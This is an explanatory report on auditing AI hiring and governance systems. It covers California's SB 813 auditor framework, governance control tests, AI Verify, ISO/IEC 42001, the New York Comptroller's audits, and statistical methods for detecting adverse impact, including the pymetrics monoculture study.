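This law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, its sponsor in the Senate, describes it as a voluntary framework. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. It must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example over conflicts of interest or misrepresentations in audit reports.

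Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), such an organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. It must reach its conclusions free of the company's control. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence. These reports need not include the results of individual audits.

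If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined it under a standard identified through this law is relevant but not conclusive. The law does not make anyone liable solely for failing to follow such a standard.

#### Objections

The software industry's main trade association opposed both bills, although one of its members, OpenAI, supported them. In a letter on SB 813, the Business Software Alliance (2026) argued that the state was creating official auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit or what the audit should cover. California had tried several times to require independent AI audits but had enacted no such requirement by July 2026. Business groups had objected to AB 1405 on the grounds that AI auditing lacked standards and rules of professional conduct. In its analysis, the Assembly committee inferred that the main obstacle to requiring audits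 was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct them, which could explain why legislators would start with the auditors.

The Business Software Alliance also warned that a state designation could lend credibility to weak auditors, because SB 813 requires no minimum experience, accreditation or independently validated methods. This objection is serious because the law only requires the agency to "consider" whether an applicant meets the listed criteria, the same word that allowed forensic laboratories to pass with weak tests. Much will depend on what the agency publishes by 2028.

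The association also objected that companies might feel obliged to buy voluntary audits as protection against lawsuits, and that California's criteria might differ from international standards. The law requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards only "to the extent practicable".

Cost could be another problem. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) recorded an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version of the registry. The enacted law lets the agency charge auditors fees up to its reasonable costs. If those costs came to $5 million a year and 100 auditors registered, each could owe $50,000 a year, which a small firm or university group would struggle to afford.

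Business Software Alliance's *BSA Letter to California’s Senate Appropriations Committee Regarding AB 1405* (2025) recommended established tools, such as impact assessments, as an alternative to audits. These tools can help a company find problems early, but without an outside check, the people responsible for a system would still choose the tests and judge the results.

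## Testing governance

Most governance tests examine a control, which is anything an organisation does to prevent or catch mistakes. Suppose that once a month a recruiter at the invented employer reads 50 rejected applications, looking for people the screening tool should have recommended. An auditor can gather three levels of evidence about this control:

- It exists on paper. The recruitment manual describes the monthly check.
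- It is in use. Dated notes from the past 12 months show who did each check and which applications they read.
- It works. The auditor adds ten wrongly rejected applications to the next batch, and the recruiter finds nearly all of them.

A recruiter can do every check on time and still find none of the ten mistakes. An experienced recruiter with no written procedure might catch most mistakes by rereading rejections, but the habit would end when that person left.

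*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes internal financial auditors as looking for a governance process that is "operating as intended", not just documented. AI checklists mostly cover only documents, which are quick to read and easy to request from any company. An auditor needs real case files to see whether staff use a control, and usually needs cases with a known right answer to see whether it works. Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions, which encourage box-ticking, and suggest asking designers to describe how they assess risk. But designers can describe a process that nobody follows, so an auditor would learn more by asking to see the last three rejections that a reviewer reversed.

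### The tests in order

The auditor first compares the organisation's inventory of AI systems with the systems staff use. To find those systems, the auditor checks contracts and software accounts and spends a morning watching recruiters work. The employer's inventory might include the screening tool but omit the general chatbot that two recruiters use to summarise CVs. Any omission is a failure, because the organisation's other controls probably don't cover the missing system.

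Journalists ran a version of this test on New York's state government. New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) reports that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies appeared in the state's first AI inventory, listing 19 programs between them. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two tools but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010. Contract records showed that the State Police and the state's homeland security agency both use Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service, but only the homeland security agency listed it. Agencies may ask to keep a tool off the public list for safety or privacy reasons, and the state did not disclose how many had done so. The journalists therefore couldn't tell whether a missing system had been forgotten or withheld, whereas an auditor with the full list could.

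Next, the auditor looks for the system's owner, a named person who can suspend it. The auditor can simply ask the recruitment manager, the IT department and the vendor separately who that is. The employer fails if they give different names, or if the person they name has left or didn't know about the role. An organisation can also assign responsibility too broadly. New York's Labor Department uses a job-matching platform from Eightfold, which faces a lawsuit over its screening practices. When a state senator asked the head of the state's technology office how it was managing such risks, he replied that agencies "are responsible for taking the risk". That answer identifies a department, but an auditor would still need the name of someone there who could switch the platform off.

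The third test is to reconstruct one past decision. The auditor picks an applicant whom the tool rejected six months ago and asks for the original CV, the text the tool extracted from it, the model version, the cut-off score, the tool's answer and a record of anything a recruiter did afterwards. The auditor then runs the same version on the same CV and compares the answers. Often the log contains the answer but not the cut-off score, or the vendor has deleted the old model. In either case, nobody can establish why the tool rejected that applicant, and the employer fails the test.

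For the human reviewers, the auditor needs to know both whether they ever overrule the system and whether they are right to. Suppose two reviewers each receive 40 rejections, of which independent recruiters have judged 20 to be correct and 20 to be mistakes:

| | Mistakes reversed | Correct rejections reversed | Share of all 40 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 45% |
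| Reviewer B | 9 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 45% |

The employer's records would show the same 45% for both reviewers, but Reviewer B does no better than chance. A reviewer who reverses nothing also fails, since half the rejections were wrong. The independent recruiters should judge the cases without seeing the tool's answer, or they may defer to it.

The auditor then follows a complaint from start to finish, preferably beginning with the applicant's original email, because a complaint that nobody logged won't appear in the complaints file. The auditor checks who investigated, what they decided, whether the applicant got an answer, and whether anyone looked for others with the same problem. If the tool misread one applicant's CV because of its layout, it probably misread others. The employer fails if it closed the complaint with a standard letter, or if it corrected that one case and left the fault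 in place. Public bodies can fail this test too. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists unresolved complaints among the problems state auditors found in New York City's enforcement of its hiring law.

Finally, the auditor checks whether changes to the tool led to new tests, by comparing the vendor's release notes and the employer's settings history with the dates of past tests. Suppose the employer tested for bias on 10 March, the vendor replaced the model on 3 June and a manager raised the cut-off score on 20 August. If nobody has tested since March, the employer has no evidence about bias in the tool it now uses. Even small changes call for new tests. Raji and colleagues cite the engineers' maxim "Change Anything Change Everything", which means that the parts of a machine-learning model depend on one another so closely that nobody can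 improve one in isolation.

### A worked test of the screening tool

The accountability criterion required the employer to have a named person with authority to overturn rejections decide every review request within 14 days. To pass, the employer must have appointed that person before the requests arrived, decided all 40 sampled requests on time, and reversed all five wrong rejections of dummy applicants.

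The employer produces an appointment letter dated 3 February, a month before the first request, so the control is documented. The reviewer's case file contains 310 requests from the following 12 months. The auditor compiles a separate list from the web form, the recruitment inbox and the phone log, and finds 326 requests after removing duplicates. Sixteen people had asked for a review and never got a case. The auditor picks 40 requests at random from this list rather than from the case file. The reviewer decided 36 of them on time and two late, after 19 and 26 days. The other two are among the sixteen without a case.

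To find out whether the reviews work, the auditor writes five applications that meet every advertised requirement but use a two-column CV layout, which the tool reads badly. Two recruiters from outside the company agree that all five applicants deserve an interview. The tool rejects all five, and each asks for a review. The reviewer reverses three of the rejections. The computer records show that in those three cases the reviewer opened the original CV. In the other two, the reviewer read only the extracted text, from which the tool had dropped the work history. The auditor writes:

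> The employer did not meet the criterion. It appointed a reviewer before the first request, but 16 of 326 requests never reached the reviewer. Of 40 sampled requests, the reviewer decided 36 within 14 days and two late, and did not decide the other two. The reviewer reversed three of five wrong rejections but upheld the other two after reading only the tool's incomplete copy of the CV. The employer should send all requests to one inbox and show reviewers the original CV first.

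An auditor who checked nothing beyond the appointment letter would have passed the employer. The sample gives only a rough idea of how common the problem is, since four failures in 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%. Even if all 40 decisions had been on time, as many as 7% of all requests could still have been late. Five dummy applicants are too few to estimate how often the reviewer misses a mistake, but they revealed a cause that the employer can fix.

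### The procedure of Raji and colleagues

Much of today's internal auditing of AI follows the pattern that Raji and colleagues set out in 2020. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google. The group wanted companies to find harm before launch, when outside auditors usually have nothing to examine. They illustrate their five-stage procedure with two hypothetical products: a photo booth that takes a picture when someone smiles, and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

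In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the product is for and which principles the company has promised to follow. They write an ethical review and an assessment of the product's likely social impact, with input from outside experts and people from marginalised groups, but they barely examine the system itself.

In the mapping stage, the auditors identify who built each part of the system and who can answer questions about it. They interview engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences. For the child abuse tool, a false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could lead to a child's death. The photo booth might not work for autistic people who smile differently. The auditors rank these risks to decide what to test.

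Next the auditors collect documents and check them against a list of what the development team should have produced. The list includes datasheets and model cards, which are now common in the industry. A datasheet records how the developers gathered a dataset and whom it covers, and a model card records a model's intended uses and how it performs for different groups. The datasheet for the photo booth's training pictures shows that only 22% of the people in them were over 46. If a document is missing, the auditors can require the team to write it.

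In the fourth stage, testing, the auditors give the system inputs designed to make it fail, such as unusual smiles or invented family profiles. They then rate each risk as high, medium or low by combining its likelihood and severity.

In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree a plan of repairs with the engineers. The company might retrain the photo booth's model on more varied faces and launch it, but delay or cancel the child abuse tool. The auditors summarise their documents in a report and file them together so that someone can later reconstruct how the company made its decisions.

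Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models, which companies seldom show to outsiders. Raji and colleagues concede that these auditors also share the company's interests and that their audits could become a way to manage its reputation. Their audit procedure doesn't specify how close to equal a system's results for different groups must be. It concentrates on the period before launch, so it does little to test whether reviewers and complaint handlers do their jobs afterwards. The paper also doesn't report a trial on a real product.

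### Singapore's AI Verify

AI Verify is a testing framework that Singapore's government launched in 2022 and made open-source in 2023. It combines process checks on how an organisation manages its system with technical tests that software runs on the model. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* now has 106 process checks under 11 principles, including 14 on accountability and nine on human oversight. A 2025 update extended it to generative AI.

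AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023), a sample report on an invented company's credit model, shows how an earlier version of the framework worked. Of 85 process checks, the company answered "Yes" to 32, "No" to 29 and "Not Applicable" to 24. "Yes" means that the company has documentary evidence. For many checks that evidence is a policy, which shows only that a control exists on paper. Other checks call for records of use, such as logs of the system's recommendations and of whether a person accepted or rejected them. An auditor would need these logs to reconstruct a decision, but they may not show whether the person decided correctly. Another check calls for evidence that the company verified a vendor's claims about accuracy.

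The technical tests measured which inputs influenced the model most, how well it performed on altered data, and how its errors differed by gender. The summary page lists three out of three "tests successfully run", which means only that the software finished. In the robustness test, the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26% when the software altered the data. The report included a warning that the model might not be robust and suggestions for improvement, but no failing grade. The company had to decide whether the differences in errors between men and women were acceptable.

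AI Verify can help a company find gaps, and an outside auditor can use its questions to check the company's answers. Completing a report is not the same as passing, so readers should look first at the "No" and "Not Applicable" answers and ask who checked the evidence behind each "Yes".

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems (the policies, roles and routines organisations use to manage their AI). Its controls include assigning roles, letting people report concerns, keeping event logs and managing suppliers. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches the standard's controls to AI Verify's checks.

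Certification is voluntary. DQS's *ISO 42001 explained* describes a two-stage audit by an accredited certification body, which issues a certificate if the organisation meets the requirements. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit each year to check that the system is still running. A separate standard for the certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, appeared in July 2025 and covers matters such as their competence, conflicts of interest and the length of audits.

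A certificate is evidence that an organisation has a documented process for identifying and treating AI risks and that an auditor has examined it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it is not evidence that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. Certifiers' advertising can obscure this difference. BSI (2025), which sells certification, describes its certificate as "confirming effective implementation", but this refers to implementation of the management system. The standard also leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to laws, contracts and circumstances. A certified vendor could record that its tool recommends fewer older applicants, judge the risk acceptable and keep selling the tool.

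The invented employer should also check what its vendor's certificate covers. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* calls the standard's concept of an organisation "quite flexible", so a certificate might not cover the whole company. Even a company-wide certificate would not cover the employer's own reviewer. A certificate also will not establish whether a vendor complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires. European standards bodies have written a separate standard, EN 18286, for that purpose.

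### The New York State Comptroller's audits

State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, who audits public bodies in New York, has examined how agencies govern their own AI. The first audit, in 2023, covered New York City from January 2019 to November 2022. The auditors sampled four agencies, responsible for child protection, policing, schools and buildings. They looked for policies and records at each agency and compared the tools the agencies used with those the city had disclosed.

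None of the four agencies had a formal policy for tracking what its AI tools were for or what they did, according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023). The city's inventory was incomplete because the education department had not reported a tool that writes personalised lesson plans, and the city published only 16 of the 23 tools that agencies reported in 2020. The buildings department kept no record of AI used by the façade inspectors it approves, because it did not consider itself responsible for overseeing that use.

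The police told the auditors that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had evaluated their facial-recognition tool, but the auditors found no evidence that the police had reviewed the evaluation or decided how accurate the tool needed to be. By contrast, the child-protection agency kept detailed records and could show that it had taken steps against bias in its tools, including a model that selects investigations for extra review.

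The 2025 audit examined the state's AI policy and four state agencies, covering January 2019 to November 2024. Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* notes that the policy was eight pages long and had two sentences on managing bias. Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025) reported that the state's technology office still had no inventory of AI systems more than a year after issuing the policy.

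The agencies' own controls were also thin. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) gives these findings:

| Agency | Use of AI | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | Monitoring prisoners' phone calls | No plan to measure the error rate; the auditors could not verify the vendor's claims about reducing bias |
| Motor Vehicles | Facial recognition, among other uses | A policy requiring reviews but no specific procedures to enforce it; facial recognition excluded from AI oversight |
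| Office for the Aging | Voice-activated companion for older people | No internal review process; no data protections in the contract |

None of the four agencies, including the Department of Transportation, had periodically reviewed its systems for accuracy or fairness, and none had trained staff on the risks. The DMV disputed some of this, saying that it had procedures for testing its document-checking AI and that its facial recognition did not count as AI. The comptroller rejected the claim about facial recognition. The audit made seven recommendations, and DiNapoli announced plans for a bill requiring regular independent audits.

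Both audits mostly found that controls were missing or existed only on paper. They don't show how often the tools made mistakes, and the error rate of the phone monitoring was unknown because the corrections department had not measured it. Eight agencies are also too few to represent all of state and city government.

A follow-up dated 27 August 2026 checked New York City's response to the 2023 audit and found all three recommendations "partially implemented", Smart Cities Dive reported. The city had not finished its rules for approving tools, defining acceptable uses, ensuring data quality or monitoring accuracy and bias. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes some progress, including a steering committee, preliminary guidance on generative AI and a new risk-assessment process. However, the risk assessments were voluntary or advisory,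 and the city still relied on agencies to report their own tools. It also had no formal process for complaints from the public. A 2025 city law requires a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, to create one. City Hall said the budget included six positions for the office, but it had announced nothing further when the follow-up appeared.

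## Comparing selection rates between groups

For a tool that recommends or rejects people, a comparison between groups usually begins with two numbers:

> selection rate = the group's recommended applicants ÷ all the group's applicants
>
> impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If the hypothetical employer's tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.39 ÷ 0.50 = 0.78. That is just below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, which is a rule of thumb rather than the legal test for discrimination.

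### Size and significance

With only 200 applicants, a gap like this could come from who happened to apply that year. Auditors often check for this with the pooled two-proportion z-test. The test assumes that the tool recommends both groups at the same underlying rate, p, and estimates p by combining the groups:

> p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)
>
> z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. The denominator of the second formula is the standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce. If the underlying rates are equal, z falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time, and auditors conventionally call such a result statistically significant.

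In the example, p is 89 ÷ 200 = 0.445 and the standard error is 0.070, so z is 0.11 ÷ 0.070, or about 1.6. Two other cases give different combinations of size and significance:

| Recommended in each group | Impact ratio | z | Below 0.8? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 and 39 of 100 | 0.78 | 1.6 | Yes | No |
| 500 of 1,000 and 390 of 1,000 | 0.78 | 4.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 5,000 of 10,000 and 4,700 of 10,000 | 0.94 | 4.2 | No | Yes |

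The impact ratio measures the size of the gap, and z measures how hard the gap would be to explain by chance. If the selection rates stay the same, having ten times as many applicants leaves the ratio unchanged but multiplies z by about three. In the last case, the tool almost certainly favours one group, but only slightly. Even so, an equal rate would have put 300 more people on the recommended list.

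In the first case, the data are compatible with anything from a 25-point advantage for men to a 3-point advantage for women. An auditor could easily misread this as a pass, but needs data on more applicants before drawing a conclusion.

The earlier example with 1,000 applicants shows why an auditor should calculate both numbers. The comparison of all Black with all white applicants just passed a threshold of 0.8, but its z is 2.5, so chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

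The ratio also depends on how selective the tool is. If a tool recommends 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is high, at 0.92, even though women are five times as likely to be rejected. If it recommends 4% of men and 2% of women, the ratio is only 0.5, even though the gap is two percentage points. A report should therefore give the selection rates and the numbers of applicants along with the ratio.

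### How pooling hides adverse impact

An auditor must also decide which applicants to count together. Researchers writing in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) ask readers to imagine a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
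|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Finance | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1.0 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule in each job, against a different group each time, and gets a perfect score overall.

Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a gap that doesn't exist within any job. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of sales applicants and 20% of accounting applicants, whether they are men or women. If 800 of 1,000 men apply for sales, 800 of 1,000 women apply for accounting, and the rest apply for the other job, the tool recommends 52% of the men and 28% of the women. The pooled ratio is 0.54, but the ratio within each job is 1.0.

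Analysing each job separately avoids both errors, but it leaves fewer applicants in each comparison. In a job with 30 applicants from each group, a tool could recommend 15 from one group and 8 from the other, a ratio of 0.53, and the gap would fall just short of significance (z = 1.9). When many jobs have few applicants, an auditor can compare the groups within each job and then combine the gaps, for example with a Mantel–Haenszel test. This can detect a modest gap that recurs across jobs, although gaps in opposite directions would still cancel out.

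### The pymetrics study

The best evidence on pooling comes from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in that role play from how random people in its database play. The model then scores each applicant and labels them "recommend" or "do not recommend".

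*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3.4 million people made through pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics could have confidential information removed from the paper but could not veto its findings.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. Dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives 0.90, so no group's ratio to the highest rate fell below 0.8.

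The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected for multiple tests | Share of the group's applications that went to the corrected positions |
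|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions that the researchers could test for Black applicants, not of all 1,746. About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one affected position. If the models had recommended every group in the affected positions at the rate of the group selected most often, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

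Without the correction, a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time would give about 39 false alarms in 772 tests, even if the tool treated every group alike. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%. The method uses each test's p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the underlying rates were equal.

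Suppose an auditor tests five jobs and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The auditor sorts them from smallest to largest and compares them with limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, which are one-fifth of 0.05, two-fifths of 0.05 and so on. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, which is the third, and flags that job and the two before it. The fourth job would have been significant if tested alone, but it is not significant after the correction.

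The uncorrected figures are still useful. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a regulator may investigate a single employer, and a regulator that chose one position in advance would run one test rather than hundreds.

Even grouping similar jobs hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematics, eight of 48 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants after the correction, but the combined ratio for the group was 0.81. In sales, only two of 64 positions showed it. The guidance for New York City's law includes an example that appears to merge data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately.

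The study found less difference by sex alone, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one. The figures for combinations of race and sex were higher, and 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against them. The method may explain part of that increase, because the highest of eight selection rates tends to be further from the rest than the highest of four.

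When an audit compares many small groups, chance also partly determines which one comes out worst. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, trained models on US census survey data and repeated the whole audit with a different random seed, which also changed the sample of people. In 58% of comparisons, a different combination of race and sex had the lowest accuracy the second time.

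Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they could not tell whether an employer could justify any of these gaps. They also studied only one vendor, whose games differ from tools that read CVs.

#### Repeated rejection

The researchers also followed people who applied to several employers through pymetrics. Of those who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. If each position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, the average in the data, about 3% would have been rejected for all four. When the researchers used each position's actual rejection rate instead, they still found that more people were rejected for every position than chance would produce, regardless of how many applications people made. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 20 people, were rejected for all ten.

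One cause is that pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so if a person plays badly once, the same result is used when they apply to another employer in that period. In addition, 42 models served positions at more than one company, and applying to two positions with the same model is in effect applying once.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. However, Kline and colleagues had designed the applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in suitability, and independent recruiters might also reject a weak applicant repeatedly, so these differences could explain some of the pymetrics pattern.

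The researchers also had pymetrics run a random sample of past applicants through 495 of its models. Every one of the 939 applicants with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. Under a more realistic assumption about where people apply, an applicant would need 25 applications to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

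An impact ratio cannot show whether a vendor's models repeatedly reject the same individuals, because the models could do this within each group while recommending every group at the same rate. An auditor with only one employer's records would not see the rejections by other employers.

#### Why earlier checks found little

Researchers at pymetrics had already published selection rates for many groups and found no gap that would prompt scrutiny under US law. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the pymetrics researchers reported only aggregate results. The new study's aggregate figures are consistent with theirs, and its researchers found adverse impact only when they analyzed each position separately.

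*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes an earlier audit of whether pymetrics checked each new model against the four-fifths rule before releasing it. The auditors read the source code and tried to get a biased model past the checks by supplying manipulated data about employees. They failed, and concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit. Pooling does not explain this favourable result. The company paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university, which received all the money before the auditors delivered their findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics.

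The release check used a reference group of past players, typically more than 10,000, with equal proportions from each demographic group. Applicants for a particular job could differ from that group, so a model could pass before release and still produce adverse impact in use. pymetrics told the auditors that it also tested models on real applicants after release, but the audit covered neither those tests nor combinations of race and sex.

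pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* summarises a more recent audit, from 2025, of the same platform, which now belongs to Harver. The auditor was BABL AI, which also did the criterion audit described earlier. In the 2024 data, Black applicants had the highest selection rate of the groups compared, at 59.0%, and every reported impact ratio was above 0.9. These results may reflect a real improvement, but they again pool all the models, so they can't rule out adverse impact in individual jobs. pymetrics calls its tools "fair and unbiased" in the summary, but BABL AI states in its report that the audit did not certify the model as "bias-free".

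### Missing demographic data

All these calculations require the auditor to know each applicant's group. Tomar writes that institutions often lack this information because they never collected it, people declined to provide it, or the records are inconsistent. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) notes that US employers depend largely on applicants choosing to report their race and sex.

#### How much the missing applicants could matter

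An auditor can calculate how far the missing information could change a selection rate. Suppose the tool recommended k of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and another x applicants are unclassified. The group's true rate is lowest if all x belong to it and the tool rejected them all. It is highest if all x belong to it and the tool recommended them all:

> k ÷ (n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (k + x) ÷ (n + x)

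If the tool recommended 50 of 100 known women and another 40 applicants are unclassified, the true rate for women lies between 36% (50 ÷ 140) and 64% (90 ÷ 140).

An auditor who can see the tool's outputs for the unclassified applicants can narrow this range. Suppose the tool recommended 20 of the 40 and rejected the other 20. The selection rate for women is lowest if, of these 40, only the 20 rejected applicants are women, which gives 50 ÷ 120, or 42%. It is highest if only the 20 recommended applicants are women, which gives 70 ÷ 120, or 58%.

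The uncertainty grows when the auditor compares two groups, because an unclassified applicant who is not in one may be in the other. Suppose the tool recommended 50 of 100 known men and 45 of 100 known women, for a ratio of 0.9, and the same 40 applicants are unclassified:

| Assumption | Men's rate | Women's rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the unclassified | 50% | 45% | 0.90, women lower |
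| The 20 recommended are men, the 20 rejected are women | 58% | 38% | 0.64, women lower |
| The 20 recommended are women, the 20 rejected are men | 42% | 54% | 0.77, men lower |

The true ratio could fall below 0.8 in either direction. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that missing data could often hide violations of the four-fifths rule in New York City's published audits.

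The fairness criterion in the earlier table let the auditor report no conclusion if sex was unknown for more than 10% of applicants. That limit is barely strict enough for a tool that recommends men and women at the same rate. Suppose an employer has 900 classified applicants, half of them women, and 100 unclassified ones, and the tool recommends 50% of the women, the men and the unclassified applicants. In the worst case, the ratio of selection rates falls from 1.0 to 0.82. If the measured ratio had been 0.9, it could fall to about 0.74. A better criterion would require the ratio to stay at or above 0.8 under the worst assumption about the unclassified applicants.

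#### When too much is missing

The bounds cover every possibility, including very unlikely ones, so they soon become too wide to be useful. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics study had no recorded race, and worst-case bounds would allow almost any selection rate for Black applicants. The study's results therefore rest on the applicants who reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues think the results underestimate the total harm, because they could not count affected applicants who didn't report their race or test positions where too few people did. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the measured ratios could be too high or too low if the people who reported their race differ from those who didn't.

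Why data are missing also matters. pymetrics told Wilson and colleagues that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey, but employers decide whether pymetrics may ask, and the later study had data on race for only 40% of applicants. If an employer forbids the question, the auditor has no demographic data for any of that employer's applicants, whatever their results. If individuals choose whether to answer, those who do may differ from those who don't. To investigate this, pymetrics compared its survey with four employers' own records, which together covered about 40,000 people. It found that people in all demographic groups were more willing to answer pymetrics than the employers. This is some reassurance, but the comparison could not include people who told neither pymetrics nor the employer.

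Some missing data matters less than it seems. In Tomar's experiment, the audit recommended a different method for reducing bias in 37% of comparisons when Tomar hid race and sex from the methods, and in 54% when Tomar reran the audit with complete data. But Tomar still used the complete data to measure the results, which a real auditor with missing records can't do.

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), New York City's rules allow an auditor to use test data instead of records from actual hiring if the historical data is too limited or lacks demographic information. Test data is an adequate substitute only if the people in it resemble the employer's applicants.

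#### Groups that an audit leaves out

An audit can also omit people whose race is known. New York City lets auditors leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) objects that this can exclude the groups the law is supposed to protect.

The exemption can conceal signs of possible bias. Under it, the 2025 audit of the pymetrics platform gave no impact ratio for 2,440 applicants of two or more races, about 1.6% of those with a recorded race. Their selection rate of 52.7% would have given a ratio of 0.89. That is above 0.8, but pymetrics describes ratios between 0.8 and 0.9 as "evidence of bias that should be monitored".

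A very small group is a poor standard for comparing other groups. In the same audit, the highest rate was 64.5%, for a group of 138 American Indian or Alaska Native women. Compared with them, men of two or more races would have had a ratio of 0.78, largely because of one small group's result. Auditors can avoid this problem by publishing every group's rate with a range of uncertainty, but choosing the comparison group only from groups above a minimum size.

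### Inferred race and sex

If applicants have not reported their race or sex, an auditor can try to infer it, for example from a first name, or from a surname and the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. Bommasani and colleagues did not try this, partly because they did not have the applicants' names.

Mistakes in inferring race usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of 500 white applicants and 40% of 500 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. If the inference mislabels a quarter of each group, the group labelled "white" contains 375 white and 125 Black applicants. The tool recommends 275 of them, or 55%. The rate for the group labelled "Black" is 45%. The measured ratio is therefore 0.82, so a tool that should fail the four-fifths rule passes.

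Inferring group membership can also exaggerate a gap. A name-based method mainly identifies Black applicants who have distinctively Black names. If a tool penalises those names in particular, the applicants identified this way will fare worse than Black applicants in general.

The criteria that Lam and colleagues wrote for New York City's law require a company to identify and justify its method of inference, but they set no maximum error rate. If some applicants have reported their race, an auditor could go further by running the inference on them, publishing how often it is wrong for each group, and recalculating the impact ratio to account for those errors. This works best if the people who reported their race resemble those who did not.

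### Tools that give scores

Some tools give each applicant a score instead of a recommendation, so the auditor has no selection rate to compare. Gerchick and colleagues explain that for these tools, New York City uses a scoring rate, the share of a group whose scores are above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then calculates the impact ratio from scoring rates, as if the employer selected the top half of its applicants.

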